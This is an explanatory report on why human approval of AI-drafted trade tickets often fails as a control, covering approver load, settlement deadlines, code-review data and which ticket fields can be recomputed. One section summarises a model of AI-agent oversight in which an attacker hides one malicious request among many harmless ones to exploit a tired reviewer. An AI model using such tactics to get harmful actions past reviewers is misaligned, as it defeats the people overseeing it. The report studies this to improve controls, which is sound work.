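# Human approval of AI-generated trade tickets: why it often fails as a control, and how to test and redesign it

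## What a trade ticket is and what the approver is asked to do

A trade ticket is the record a financial firm's systems use to execute or book a trade. It lists the instrument, side (buy or sell), quantity, price, counterparty, account and settlement terms (when and how the security and the money change hands). For trades agreed by phone or chat, someone has traditionally typed in these fields. Banks, brokers and asset managers now let AI systems fill in some of these tickets and ask a person, the approver, to accept each one before it takes effect. Vendors and regulators usually call this keeping a "human in the loop".

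"Human approval" covers quite different jobs. One approver may be a trader checking the details of a deal she made two minutes ago, while another may be an operations clerk looking at a payment for a trade he never saw.

### One ticket from message to settlement

In an invented example, a client asks its broker over chat to buy €5 million face value of a company's 4% bond due in 2031, at no more than 98.40, and to split the bonds 60/40 between two funds. Someone at the broker, or an AI system, turns the message into a ticket. The broker's software checks the ticket against the firm's limits, and a trader or supervisor accepts it. This acceptance is the dealing-room approval, and it comes before the order leaves the firm. The order then goes to a trading venue, or to several dealers at once as a request for quote (RFQ), and somebody sells the client the bonds.

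Operations staff then book the trade, which means entering it in the system that records the firm's positions and risk. They allocate €3 million to one fund and €2 million to the other, confirm the trade by comparing its terms with the counterparty's record, and pay. Bond prices are per 100 of face value, so at 98.40 the bonds cost €4,920,000. The buyer also owes the seller the interest that has built up since the last coupon. If 90 days of a 360-day year have passed, that interest is €5,000,000 × 4% × 90/360 = €50,000, and the total payment is €4,970,000. Firms differ in which of these steps need a person's approval, but bookings, changed allocations and the release of payments often do.

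The consequences of a mistake depend on where the approver sits on this path. If a trader approves a ticket for €50 million instead of €5 million and the order fills, somebody owns €45 million of unwanted bonds and has to sell them at whatever price they can get. A booking error doesn't change the agreed trade, but it makes the firm's records wrong, and everyone who hedges or reports from those records uses the wrong position until somebody notices. The counterparty keeps its own record of the trade, so confirmation can expose a booking error that an approver in operations missed. Before an order goes out, the ticket can only be checked against the client's message.

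### Maker-checker and automatic blocks

Firms use human and software controls at both stages. The human control, called maker-checker or four-eyes, requires one person to enter a transaction and a different person to approve it.

AI drafting disrupts the maker-checker rule. The trader who used to write the ticket now reviews one that software wrote, so the maker has become the checker. If the firm counts the trader's approval as its check, one person sees the ticket instead of two. The firm can keep a second human approver, but both people then start from the same AI draft.

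The software side consists of limits. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*, which concerns a mistaken order of May 2022, has the definitions that matter here. A hard block stops an order that hits a control threshold, and the individual trader cannot override it. A soft block is a warning at such a threshold that the trader can override, after which the trade proceeds. (EU supervisors treat hard blocks as mandatory and soft blocks as strongly recommended, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a law firm's summary.)

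Typical thresholds limit the order's size, how far its price is from the market price, or the position it would create. None of them depends on what the client's message says. In the invented order, a ticket for €50 million might well hit a size limit, but a ticket to sell €5 million when the client said buy would pass, as would one that put the whole purchase into the wrong fund. Blocks therefore limit the damage from very large errors, but the approver still has to catch the ordinary-sized ones.

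### Where AI enters the path

A gas desk gives the clearest example of AI drafting. American traders of physical natural gas agree most of their deals in chat, using heavy abbreviation, and then copy the details into an energy trading risk management (ETRM) system. In September 2025 the data company ipushpull and the gas trader Koch Energy Services launched a tool that does the copying. A-Team Insight's *ipushpull and Koch Automate OTC Gas Trade Booking with Gen AI Agent* describes how a bot in the chat platform picks up the conversation and a large language model turns it into fields. The model uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means the software looks up relevant stored material and supplies it with the request. The trader gets a finished deal ticket, amends it if necessary, and clicks to book it. Each edit adds to a profile of that trader's shorthand for instruments and delivery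 points.

Approval here comes after the two traders have agreed terms in the chat, so it serves to protect the firm's books. The approver is unusually well placed to check the ticket because they made the deal themselves.

In Markets Media's *ipushpull Debuts LLM Agent for Commodity Trade Lifecycle* (2025), a press release from ipushpull, Koch's director of natural gas trading says that 25 traders had put more than 35,000 trades through the tool, that input time fell by about 75% and that errors were "significantly reduced". Matthew Cheung, ipushpull's chief executive, told A-Team Insight that the trader's review "guarantees the accuracy of the trade booking". Neither company supported these claims with an error rate from before or after, or with the share of drafts that traders had to correct. It is plausible that errors fell, because the tool removes retyping and should reduce the number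 of trades that people forget to book. But the review could guarantee accuracy only if every trader spotted every wrong draft. The time saving may also make errors harder to catch, because a trader who spends less time entering a ticket has less time to notice a mistake. If the trader books a wrong ticket without editing it, the software gets no correction to learn from.

LTX, a corporate bond trading platform owned by the financial technology company Broadridge, puts AI earlier in the path. Its BondGPT application began in 2023 as a way to ask questions about the bond market. According to A-Team Insight's *LTX Brings Agentic Capabilities to BondGPT, Moving From Answers to Execution*, users can now build agents (programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal) that watch the market, create a ticket, choose dealers, launch an RFQ, accept a price and execute. LTX's *From Insight into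 Action*, a promotional interview, gives an example. A trader wants ten-year telecom bonds with a certain credit rating and a spread of more than 100 basis points, which dealers are offering at a spread 10 basis points wider than at yesterday's close. (The spread is the bond's extra yield over a benchmark, and a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.) The agent monitors dealers' offers and completed trades, and when a bond meets the criteria, it fills in the ticket and alerts the trader.

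If the trader then has to approve, that approval comes before any deal exists. The trader also has to judge the bond the software found, and perhaps the dealers it picked, rather than just check a transcription. Automatic execution with no approval is already live, though LTX's chief executive, Jim Kwiatkowski, told A-Team Insight that clients mostly use the agents for monitoring and alerts. He expects clients to begin with human approval and delegate more as they gain trust. When asked what happens if an agent acts on a stale or mispriced condition, he said that the trader sets the parameters and scope of every action in advance. Those guardrails limit the agent, but a stale price inside the permitted range still produces a ticket that satisfies every rule.

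Retail brokers have gone furthest, and their customers are the approvers. Most of their AI trading services use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. Scalable Capital, a German bank with more than a million customers, opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August 2026. Hong (2026) reports in *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers* that the assistant can prepare an order but customers must approve trades before execution.

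At Interactive Brokers, a large American broker, the approval step became optional within months. The June press release from Interactive Brokers (2026) had "The Client Approves Every Trade" in its subtitle, and drafted orders waited in a dedicated tab until the client submitted them. By 22 October, connected AI platforms could submit orders without approval for each trade, according to Bulusu (2026) in *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface*. The broker confines this mode to a separate partition with its own cash and a restricted range of products. To qualify, a client must execute at least ten trades over two weeks in "Review & Approve" mode, according to Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*, although the company plans to offer an eligibility test as an alternative. Because the trading requirement counts executed trades, a client who approved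 ten drafts without reading them would meet it.

In May 2026, Robinhood let customers connect outside agents to a separate account. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that customers got a notification for every trade, but a notification after the event is not an approval. In September, Robinhood offered simpler agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. These agents come with a confirmation step, but *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes it as something users can opt for.

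### Four kinds of wrong ticket

It helps to separate four kinds of ticket error, because the approver has to compare the ticket with something different to catch each one.

| Kind of error | In the invented bond order | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied wrongly from the instruction | The ticket has €50 million for €5 million, or "sell" for "buy" | The client's message |
| Calculated wrongly | The payment leaves out the built-up interest: €4,920,000 for €4,970,000 | The same sum, done again from its inputs |
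| Produced by a wrong model or stale data | The client left the price to the broker, and the software proposes 98.40 from yesterday's quotes when the market has fallen to 97.10 | A fresh price from another source |
| A poor trade, correctly written down | The fund already holds too much of this company's debt | Knowledge of the fund and a view of the trade |

People make all of these errors without AI. The Citigroup trader in the 2022 case made a copying error. The FCA (2024) found that the trader had entered a figure in the unit quantity field that belonged in the field for notional value (the total market value of the trade).

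The stale-price ticket in the table would cost the buyer up to €65,000, but its arithmetic is right and it matches what the client wrote, so rereading it won't reveal the problem. A copying error can be missed in a similar way. If the software wrongly copies €50 million from the message and calculates the interest and allocation from that figure, all the numbers on the ticket will agree, and an approver who only looks for inconsistencies will find none.

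Hong describes a test by the investment firm Elm Wealth that illustrates the poor trade. The researchers gave four AI models old newspaper front pages with market-moving news, withheld what the markets then did, and had the models place simulated trades. Claude beat human players in 76% of about 200 sessions. But across the models the average position in stocks was 7 to 12 times capital, which the researchers thought risked a catastrophic loss. Nobody approved tickets in this game, but a ticket for one of those positions could have listed the instrument, side, quantity and price correctly, and the only good reason to reject it would have been that the trade was far too big.

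The Koch trader's click is mainly a check for copying errors. A trader who approves a BondGPT ticket has to check for all four kinds of error, and the last two are probably the hardest to catch. Knowing that a human approves a ticket is therefore of little use without knowing which errors that person could have caught.

### What approval needs to count as a control

An approval is a control only if the approver could have rejected the ticket for being wrong. To do that, the approver needs four things.

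- **Information.** The approver must be able to see what the ticket should match. The ipushpull tool does reasonably well here, since it links each booking to the original conversation. An approver who sees only the finished ticket can judge whether it looks odd and not much else.
- **Time.** There must be enough of it to make the comparison before the order has to go or the payment deadline passes.
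- **Competence.** A gas trader can read the desk's abbreviations, but a colleague from another desk may not. Private investors vary enormously, and some will not know what a stop-limit order is.
- **Authority to refuse.** The approver must be able to say no to the person who wants the trade done, and the system must then actually hold the ticket.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has a similar test. Its June 2026 consultation text, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, calls oversight meaningful when people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". Ability can be read to include information and competence. Incentive is a useful addition, because an approver who is fully able to refuse a ticket may still find it easier to approve it. The test does not mention time,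 which is a strange omission given how quickly trading desks work. The FSB does suggest elsewhere that human approval of every AI decision may suit work where accuracy matters more than speed, but its example is approving a health insurance claim.

Vendors and brokers often also justify the approval step by saying that it settles who is responsible. Cheung describes the trader as "ultimately responsible", and Interactive Brokers tells clients that they are responsible for all orders from their account and must review drafts carefully. This may well decide who bears the loss, but it doesn't make an error more likely to be caught, and a customer with full responsibility may have little of the competence needed to catch one.

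### How far adoption has gone

In wholesale markets, AI-written tickets were still an early use in 2026. *AI in Trading* (2026), a February review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body whose members include large banks and investors, draws on discussions with practitioners. It lists converting chat and phone requests into trade tickets among its sample uses, and classes this as a "support tool" that typically does not face the market. The list includes both established and experimental applications, so inclusion does not show that a use is widespread. The most commonly cited use was a more modest one, producing forecasts and liquidity measures that feed into conventional trading systems. FMSB also wrote that generative AI was not understood to be in use in direct trading, and that price collars, size limits and similar controls sit outside the AI layer. The FSB's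 June text similarly found banks "more cautious" about using AI for core financial decisions in the front office than for operations and risk management.

Part of that picture quickly became outdated. BondGPT's agents can now execute trades in a wholesale market, though few clients seem to let them, and the retail launches fall outside FMSB's intended scope. But access to these agents is a poor measure of how much people use them. By Robinhood's own count, over 150,000 customers, or about half a percent of its customer base, had opened accounts for agents by late September.

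Direct evidence on how well people approve AI-generated tickets appears to be scarce. The FMSB review has no figures on errors that approvers caught or missed, and neither ipushpull nor LTX gives a detection rate (the share of wrong tickets that the approver stops) with its accuracy claims. Firms may have some evidence in their own logs. Koch's tool, for instance, learns from traders' edits, which could presumably be counted. But edits show only the errors that traders noticed. Other errors surface later, through a mismatched confirmation or an unexplained position, and some may never surface. For now, the closest substitutes are evidence from human errors in trading and payments, and from experiments and approval work in other fields.

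## How many seconds the approver has for each ticket

An approver who knows the business and has the client's message on screen still needs time to compare that message with the ticket. A firm can work out beforehand whether she will have enough time. The check time is how long a competent approver needs to check one ticket properly. The time budget is how long she has for each ticket, given how many arrive and how soon they must be sent. If the budget is shorter than the check time, some tickets will miss their deadline or go through without a proper check.

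For the bond order in the earlier example, an approver might spend 40 seconds comparing the ticket with the client's message, 25 recalculating the payment and 25 looking up a fresh price, for a total of 90 seconds. These figures are illustrative, and real ones will vary a lot between products. A firm can measure its own by timing good approvers when they have no queue to rush through.

### Load and waiting

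Load is the share of the approver's time that proper checking would take up:

load = tickets arriving × check time ÷ approver time available

At a load above 1 there is more checking than time, so the approver falls further behind for as long as tickets keep arriving at that rate. Delays start well before that, because tickets don't arrive at even intervals. Three may turn up in one minute and none in the next five, and the approver can't save up the idle minutes for the next cluster. For a single approver, with tickets arriving at random and check times that vary widely, queueing theory has a simple formula:

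average wait before the check starts = check time × load ÷ (1 − load)

The term 1 − load is the approver's spare time, and the wait grows sharply as it shrinks. With a 90-second check, the average wait is 90 seconds at a load of 0.5, four and a half minutes at 0.75, thirteen and a half minutes at 0.9 and nearly half an hour at 0.95. Going from 0.9 to 0.95 adds only about 6% to the work, but it halves the spare time and so roughly doubles the wait. (If every check took exactly 90 seconds, the waits would be half as long, but they would rise in the same way.)

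The "time available" in the load formula is easy to overstate. An approver on an eight-hour shift spends part of it on lunch, phone calls and following up with colleagues about tickets she has sent back. An approver whose main job is trading may have only an hour or two for approvals.

### One approver before and after AI drafting

Suppose a desk has one approver, who works from 9:00 to 17:00 and needs 90 seconds to check a ticket properly. People type in 240 tickets a day. After the firm introduces AI drafting, the number rises to 1,200. In both cases, 40% of the day's tickets arrive in the last half hour.

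| | 240 tickets a day | 1,200 tickets a day |
|---|---|---|
| Checking needed | 6 hours | 30 hours |
| Load over the whole day | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| Average time budget per ticket | 120 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Tickets in the last half hour | 96 | 480 |
| Time budget in the last half hour | about 19 seconds | under 4 seconds |

At 240 tickets a day, the approver has 19 seconds per ticket in the last half hour for a check that takes 90. She can check 20 of the 96 tickets properly, and the other 76 have to wait or go through on a glance. So this approval step was already weak at the busiest time of day before AI. A manager who looked only at daily totals would have missed this, because checking all 240 tickets takes six hours of an eight-hour day.

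At 1,200 tickets, the approver is overloaded all day. Outside the final rush, 96 tickets arrive every hour and she can check 40. During the half-hour rush, 480 arrive and she can check 20. To check them all properly in that time, the firm would need 24 approvers, up from five before.

If the software only types up deals that people have already agreed, as at Koch's gas desk, the number of tickets depends on the number of deals, and the approver's load may hardly change. AI drafting increases the number of tickets if drafting time had limited it. An agent that watches the bond market all day can propose trades that no trader would have had time to look for, and a firm can split orders more finely once each extra ticket takes almost no effort to write. Load also rises if the firm cuts staff because drafting has become quick, since the remaining approvers then cover more desks. A fivefold increase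 is a deliberately large assumption, but even a modest increase strains a desk that starts at a load of 0.75. The load is 0.94 with 300 tickets a day and 1 with 320.

An approver who falls behind can let the queue grow or spend less time on each ticket. If she cuts her check to 20 seconds, she gets through 1,200 tickets in six hours and forty minutes, and apart from the closing rush the queue stays manageable. A manager who put those 20 seconds into the load formula would get 0.83 and conclude that one approver was enough. The formula needs the time that a proper check takes, and a log of a busy desk gives only the time the approver could spare. A short queue is therefore poor evidence that people are checking the tickets. (How haste affects accuracy is a matter for the section on missed errors.)

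### Deadlines and the rushes they cause

Some deadlines fall before the trade is executed. Orders for the closing auction must reach the exchange before it starts, and many funds want the closing price because they value their holdings at it. A ticket still in the queue when the auction starts is too late. A request for quotes (RFQ) allows even less time, because dealers hold their prices only briefly. If the prices stand for 60 seconds, a 90-second check takes too long even with nothing else in the queue, and adding approvers doesn't help. The firm has to shorten the check or do part of it before asking for prices, for instance by comparing the instrument, side and quantity with the client's message first and leaving only the price for the end.

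After the trade, the deadline comes from settlement. According to the FCA's *About T+1 settlement*, the United States, Canada, Mexico and Argentina moved in May 2024 to T+1, meaning the security and the money change hands one business day after the trade. The EU will follow on 11 October 2027, and Switzerland plans to move in the same month. The UK government's *Mandating T+1 settlement in the UK* also sets 11 October 2027 for the UK, though the legislation published with it was still a draft. The FCA expects UK firms to be ready to test their new systems by the end of 2026.

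The approver will notice the change in Europe from 7 December 2026, when a broker must receive its professional clients' allocations and written confirmations by 23:00 Central European Time on the day of the trade. The previous deadline was noon on the next business day, so clients lose thirteen hours. They must also send the information in a format that software can read. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending the regulatory technical standards* (2026) contains the details. The EU published it in its Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Legal 500's *Getting Set For T+1* (2026).

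If the invented desk belongs to an asset manager and its tickets are allocations, an approver who receives 240 tickets a day has 76 left at 17:00, which take just under two hours to check. Under the old rule, she could finish them the next morning before noon. Now she has to stay until about 18:55, or somebody else has to take over. That is unpleasant but possible, so this deadline is easier to meet than that of a closing auction. At 1,200 tickets a day, she can't finish in time. Even if she checked without a break until 23:00, she would get through 560 and leave 640.

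Britain's plan sets its deadline a few hours later. The Accelerated Settlement Technical Group (2025), an industry body, wants all settlement instructions to reach the central securities depository, which transfers the securities, by 05:59 UK time on the day after the trade. Firms can process instructions overnight, but few will have an approver working then.

The total working time left under T+1 is uncertain. The Commission cites a 2022 estimate from AFME, a trade association for banks and other wholesale market firms, that the move from two days to one may leave two core business hours between the end of trading and the start of settlement. AFME's members bear the cost of the change, so the estimate may be pessimistic. The official answer to the shortage of time is more automation. ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, calls automation and standardisation "essential" in its *Statement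 on T+1 preparations* (2026) and reports that firms' preparations are uneven. Automation should relieve approvers if it removes retyping and mismatched records, but if it mainly produces tickets faster, the same people will have more to approve by an earlier deadline.

### What code reviewers did when drafts multiplied

No bank, broker or asset manager appears to have published a log of how long its approvers spend on AI-drafted tickets. The discussion of why approving is easier than rejecting covers some public review times from foreclosure and insurance work. The closest logged case of AI producing drafts faster than people can check them comes from software. Programmers submit a change as a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before it joins the main code. This is a form of maker-checker, and the systems that manage pull requests record every step.

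*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they completed. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests and 1.5 times as many reviewers as in early 2025, so each reviewer handled about twice as many requests. The median request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the work per reviewer probably more than doubled.

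The median reviewer still made about three reviews with comments a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The share of requests that got a human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share that got automated review rose from 19% to 84%. According to He and colleagues, the company kept up by routing work around human review rather than reviewing faster.

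An approval without comment may still follow a careful reading, so these figures don't prove rubber-stamping. Requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than comparable requests and took about 20% longer from first review to completion, so reviewers seem to have treated AI work with some care, even as human review declined across the company. The share of requests that only undid an earlier change, a rough measure of how much bad code gets through, fell slightly. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that such measures miss many defects.

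The differences between the software company and a trading desk mostly favour the company, so the same growth in volume would probably do more damage on the desk. The company could let requests wait, and the slower reviews suggest that it often did. Its engineers could also undo a faulty change. An approver facing an expiring quote can do neither, because an unapproved ticket lapses and a wrong one, once approved, becomes a position that the firm has to sell.

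Open-source projects show something similar among the heaviest users of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often a human other than the author reviewed pull requests in public AI research code. The rate stayed at about 80% for requests with no sign of AI, but fell below 30% for people running fleets of agents. These developers already worked with less review than most, since humans reviewed only about half of their requests in early 2024, before such tools were in use. Across all requests with signs of AI, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower than for the rest, and this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. The large drop is therefore evidence mainly about people who produce code on a very large scale, and weaker evidence about everyone who uses an AI assistant.

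Giving the approver an AI checker may not shorten the human check, and may even lengthen it if the approver has to verify the checker's remarks too. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 82% of 2,590 respondents had used AI to review code, but the results did not support the idea that this solves the problem of volume. The correlation can't settle the question, because overloaded people are more likely to use AI, as interviews suggested.

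Firms could easily produce the missing evidence for trade tickets, because approval screens can record when a ticket opens and when someone accepts it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking this interval, called dwell time, along with the age of the queue and approvals per hour. It also recommends a maximum review load for each reviewer, set by risk level and time of day. If tickets exceed that limit, the system must slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

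Dwell time is the most useful of these measures, but it can only show that a check didn't happen, not that it did. A ticket open for four seconds can't have had a 90-second check, but one open for ten minutes may have had no check at all while the approver was on the phone. The firm should also look at dwell time by half hour, because on a desk like the invented one the daily average would hide the rush.

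### A model of a tiring approver

The load formula assumes that the approver's hundredth check is as good as her first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) drops that assumption. It considers a coding agent that asks to run commands or change files. Software called the guard scores each request for risk from 0 to 100. Requests below a threshold go ahead automatically, and the rest go to a human reviewer. Lowering the threshold sends her more of the dangerous requests, but the extra reviewing tires her, so she mistakenly approves more of them.

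The tiring is an assumption. Turan supposes that the reviewer catches every dangerous request up to a capacity of C reviews. Each further review then takes two percentage points off her chance of catching one, down to a floor of 20%. With ℓ for the number of reviews so far:

reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (ℓ − C), once ℓ is above C

In Turan's simulation, more human review made the system less safe beyond a certain point. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes in her first 25 reviews, but catches only 60% of dangerous requests by the 45th and 20% by the 65th. Turan tested this on 125 requests that he had labelled himself, weighted towards difficult ones. With a capacity of 25, sending her every request let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending her 64% of requests let 42% through. With a capacity of 50, the best share to send was 72%, which let 22% through,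 compared with 39% when she saw everything.

That result follows from the assumed curve, as Turan says, and no person reviewed anything in the simulation. His example of an attacker who hides one malicious request among 50 harmless ones also depends on the curve. If the guard sends 88% of the harmless requests to the reviewer, she has seen 44 of them, which is 19 more than her capacity of 25. At 2 percentage points for each extra request, her failure rate is 38%, though Turan reports 40%. The example helps show how many routine approvals could help a malicious request get through, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is.

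The model's numbers would be absurd if applied literally to a trading desk. An approver with a capacity of 50 would reach the 20% floor after 90 tickets, which at the invented desk is early afternoon on an ordinary day before AI, and she would stay there through the closing rush. The model doesn't account for breaks or elapsed time, so 90 tickets tire her as much over five hours as over ten minutes. It also treats her as perfect when fresh, which is too optimistic. The general idea that an extra ticket takes attention away from other tickets is much more plausible than any of the parameters, and it is one reason to consider sending fewer tickets to people when redesigning the step.

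Turan also measured agreement on which requests were risky, again using a language model instead of human reviewers. He had the model play a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 requests safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe.

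How far Turan's argument applies to trade tickets depends on the kind of error in the ticket. He limits it to matters of judgement and excludes fields such as banking fraud, where the truth eventually comes out. Two approvers who both check a miscopied quantity should agree that it is wrong. But sensible people differ on whether a fund already holds too much of a company's debt, so an approver could read that ticket carefully and still accept a trade her colleague would have refused. More time per ticket would not remove that disagreement.

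### What a proper check costs

Human review can cost more than running the AI. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* puts human oversight at 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a customer-service agent in banking, and tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) at only 20 to 25%. McKinsey gives no method for these figures, which exclude fixed costs such as infrastructure and cover customer service rather than trade approval. For a related task, signing up new bank customers, McKinsey expects risk and business experts to review 10 to 20% of the agent's runs. Requiring a person to approve every ticket would mean five to ten times as many reviews.

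McKinsey's advice is to reduce the number of exceptions and "simplify review processes". Simplifying may be sensible if it means putting the client's message next to the ticket so that the approver doesn't have to hunt for it. It may also mean asking her to look at less, which makes errors easier to miss. Both changes cut the cost of review, and the accounts don't show which one produced the saving.

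A firm can estimate how many more errors a longer check must catch to justify its cost. If an approver costs €60 an hour, a 90-second check costs €1.50 and a 24-second check costs €0.40. The invented desk, with 1,200 tickets a day, has time only for the 24-second check. If one ticket in a thousand is wrong and each escaped error costs €5,000 on average, errors would cost €5 per ticket without any check. The longer check costs €1.10 more, so it pays if it raises the detection rate by at least 22 percentage points, say from 50% to 72%. If the average error costs €50,000, an improvement of about two points is enough. The firm can easily look up wages and should be able to estimate the cost of an error roughly from its loss records, but it can only learn the detection rates by testing its approvers at both speeds.

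## Which parts of a ticket the approver can recompute

In the bond example, the approver can check the ticket in 90 seconds because she can derive every figure herself. Tickets for some other products contain figures that she couldn't check this way in a whole day. To judge an approval step, a firm therefore has to establish what the approver would need to recompute each field, that is, to derive its value from its inputs without relying on the system that produced it.

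| Field | What an independent check needs | How far the approver can get |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument, side, quantity, account, price limit | The client's message | She can compare them directly |
| Settlement date | The market's convention and a holiday calendar | She can count the days |
| Built-up interest, allocations, total payment | Arithmetic on fields she has already checked | She can redo the sum |
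| Price of a liquid bond, share or currency | A fresh quote from another source | She can look it up, and small differences will remain |
| Price of a complex derivative, or size of an optimised hedge | The pricing model, its parameters and the market data it used | She can test whether the figure is possible |
| The decision to trade | A forecast | She can check the reasons but not the conclusion |

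### A forward, a basket and a barrier option

An FX forward is an agreement to exchange two currencies on a later date at a rate the two sides fix now. Suppose a client buys €20 million for dollars, to be delivered in 90 days. The spot rate (the rate for exchanging the currencies now) is 1.1600 dollars per euro, and three-month interest rates are 3.8% in dollars and 2.0% in euros. A bank can cover itself by buying the euros today. It then gives up dollar interest and earns euro interest, and the forward rate makes up the difference:

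forward = 1.1600 × (1 + 0.038 × 90/360) ÷ (1 + 0.020 × 90/360) = 1.1652

The client therefore pays $23,304,000. With the spot rate and interest rates on screen, the approver can do this calculation in under a minute. A shortcut is to take a quarter of the 1.8-percentage-point difference in interest rates, which is 0.45%, and multiply it by 1.16 to get 0.0052.

If the software subtracted this adjustment instead of adding it, the ticket would show 1.1548 and the payment would be $208,000 too low. An approver who knows that the currency with the higher interest rate is cheaper forward than spot would notice the error without a calculator. The check also catches a stale spot rate or a wrong date, as long as her rates don't come from the feed the software used. It won't catch a slightly poor price, because two good sources may well differ by a tenth of a percentage point on an interest rate, which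 changes the payment by about $5,800.

For a basket of shares, the arithmetic is easy, but there is too much of it to do by hand. Suppose a client sends its broker a file listing 400 companies and asks it to sell $80 million of shares in total. At ten seconds a line, the approver would need over an hour to read each line and multiply the number of shares by the price. A program can add up the lines instantly, and she can then compare the total, the number of lines and the side with the client's message. The $80 million must come from that message, because checking the lines against a total on the ticket would show only that the ticket is consistent with itself.

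Checking the total is a good way to catch a huge error, such as the confusion of quantity and value in Citigroup's 2022 basket, but it works much less well for a mistake in one line. The average line here is $200,000. An extra zero would make it $2 million but raise the total by only 2.25%, which an approver might attribute to market movements since the client's estimate. If the software picks a company with a similar name and sells the right dollar amount of it, the total doesn't change. Catching that requires comparing every line with the client's file, which is a job for a separate program. If the client had sent only a target, such as $80 million with the sector weights unchanged, there would be no list to compare.

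The approver usually can't recompute the price of a barrier option. Suppose a company buys the right to purchase €10 million at $1.16 per euro in six months, but loses this right if the euro touches $1.22 before then. To reproduce the price on the ticket, the approver would need the pricing model, its parameters and a snapshot of the market data from the moment the software ran, and she usually has none of these.

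She can still test bounds. The option can't be worth less than nothing, and it can't be worth more than the same option without the barrier, because the barrier can only take payoffs away. For an ordinary option to buy at today's market rate, traders use a rule of thumb:

price ≈ 0.4 × spot rate × volatility × √(time in years)

Volatility measures how much the rate tends to move in a year. At 8%, the rule gives 0.4 × 1.16 × 0.08 × 0.707 = 0.026 dollars per euro, or about $262,000 for the whole contract. A ticket priced at $400,000 must therefore be wrong. But if the two currencies have equal interest rates and volatility is constant, the barrier option is worth only about $34,000 under the standard formula. A ticket priced at $150,000, more than four times that value, would still pass the test. A specialist could lower the ceiling to about $86,000 by ignoring the path the rate takes and pricing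 a contract that pays only if the euro ends between 1.16 and 1.22.

Intuition is not much help in checking the barrier option's price either. If volatility rises from 8% to 10%, the ordinary option's value rises to about $327,000, while the barrier option's falls to about $21,000 because the euro is more likely to touch 1.22. Models that give the same prices for ordinary options can give different prices for barrier options, so even an approver with her own model may get a different price from the one on a correct ticket.

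Optimised hedges have the same problem. Suppose a bond portfolio loses €50,000 for every basis point that yields rise, and the software proposes selling 600 futures contracts that each gain €80 for the same move. The approver can quickly confirm that the hedge gains €48,000, which offsets nearly all of the loss. She can't tell whether a different mix of contracts would have been better, because that depends on the optimiser's assumptions about how short and long yields move together. The €50,000 and the €80 are also model outputs. For AI that is hard to explain, the FSB suggests that firms consider "compensating controls". Bounds and quotes from several dealers are obvious candidates, but a firm should record that the approver tested bounds, not that she checked the price.

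### The decision to trade

Suppose an AI recommends buying a telecom bond because its spread has widened by 10 basis points since yesterday. The approver can look up both spreads and confirm that the fund has the cash and is allowed to hold the bond. She can't check whether the bond is worth buying, because that depends on future prices.

Later prices don't settle the matter either, since a sensible trade can lose money and a reckless one can make it. If an AI's recommendations are right 55% of the time, it takes roughly 600 independent trades to distinguish its record from coin tossing by the usual statistical standards. An approver who sees ten trades a week would need more than a year to see that many, and the firm will probably have changed the model by then.

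In *In Search of Verifiability*, a paper on AI-assisted decisions, Fok and Weld (2023) point out that some problems have no verifiable answer. One of their examples is an earlier experiment on predicting stock prices, in which the AI's written rationale did not let people verify its prediction. They also distinguish between judging a person's reliance on an AI by the outcome and judging it by the person's strategy. For a single trade, the only fair test is the strategy, meaning whether the approver acted reasonably on what she could know. Her approval can be a useful second opinion, especially on size and concentration, but a firm cannot count it as a check that the trade is right, because no one can perform that check.

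### Running the AI again

If the AI drafts a ticket twice and the two versions match, a figure the approver can't recompute may still be wrong, because both drafts use the same inputs and the same software. If the data feed still has yesterday's price of 98.40, both tickets will use it. Some desks write "m" for thousand and "mm" for million, and a model that misreads this once will probably do so again.

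A mismatch is not clear evidence of an error, because language models can give different outputs for identical requests, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) tested five models on financial tasks, 16 times per condition. Two small models gave identical outputs every time, while one with 120 billion parameters did so in only 12.5% of runs. Their test counted any difference in wording, so many of these mismatches would not matter on a ticket. They also checked whether the figures matched, but allowed a 5% tolerance, which would be €250,000 on a €5 million order.

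A model can repeat a wrong answer perfectly, so repeatability doesn't support Khatchadourian and Franco's conclusion that small models are better suited to regulated work. Small size doesn't guarantee repeatability either. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model produced distinct outputs in about 9% of repeated runs. Khatchadourian and Franco themselves cite work that traces most of the variation to how providers batch requests, since batch size changes with demand.

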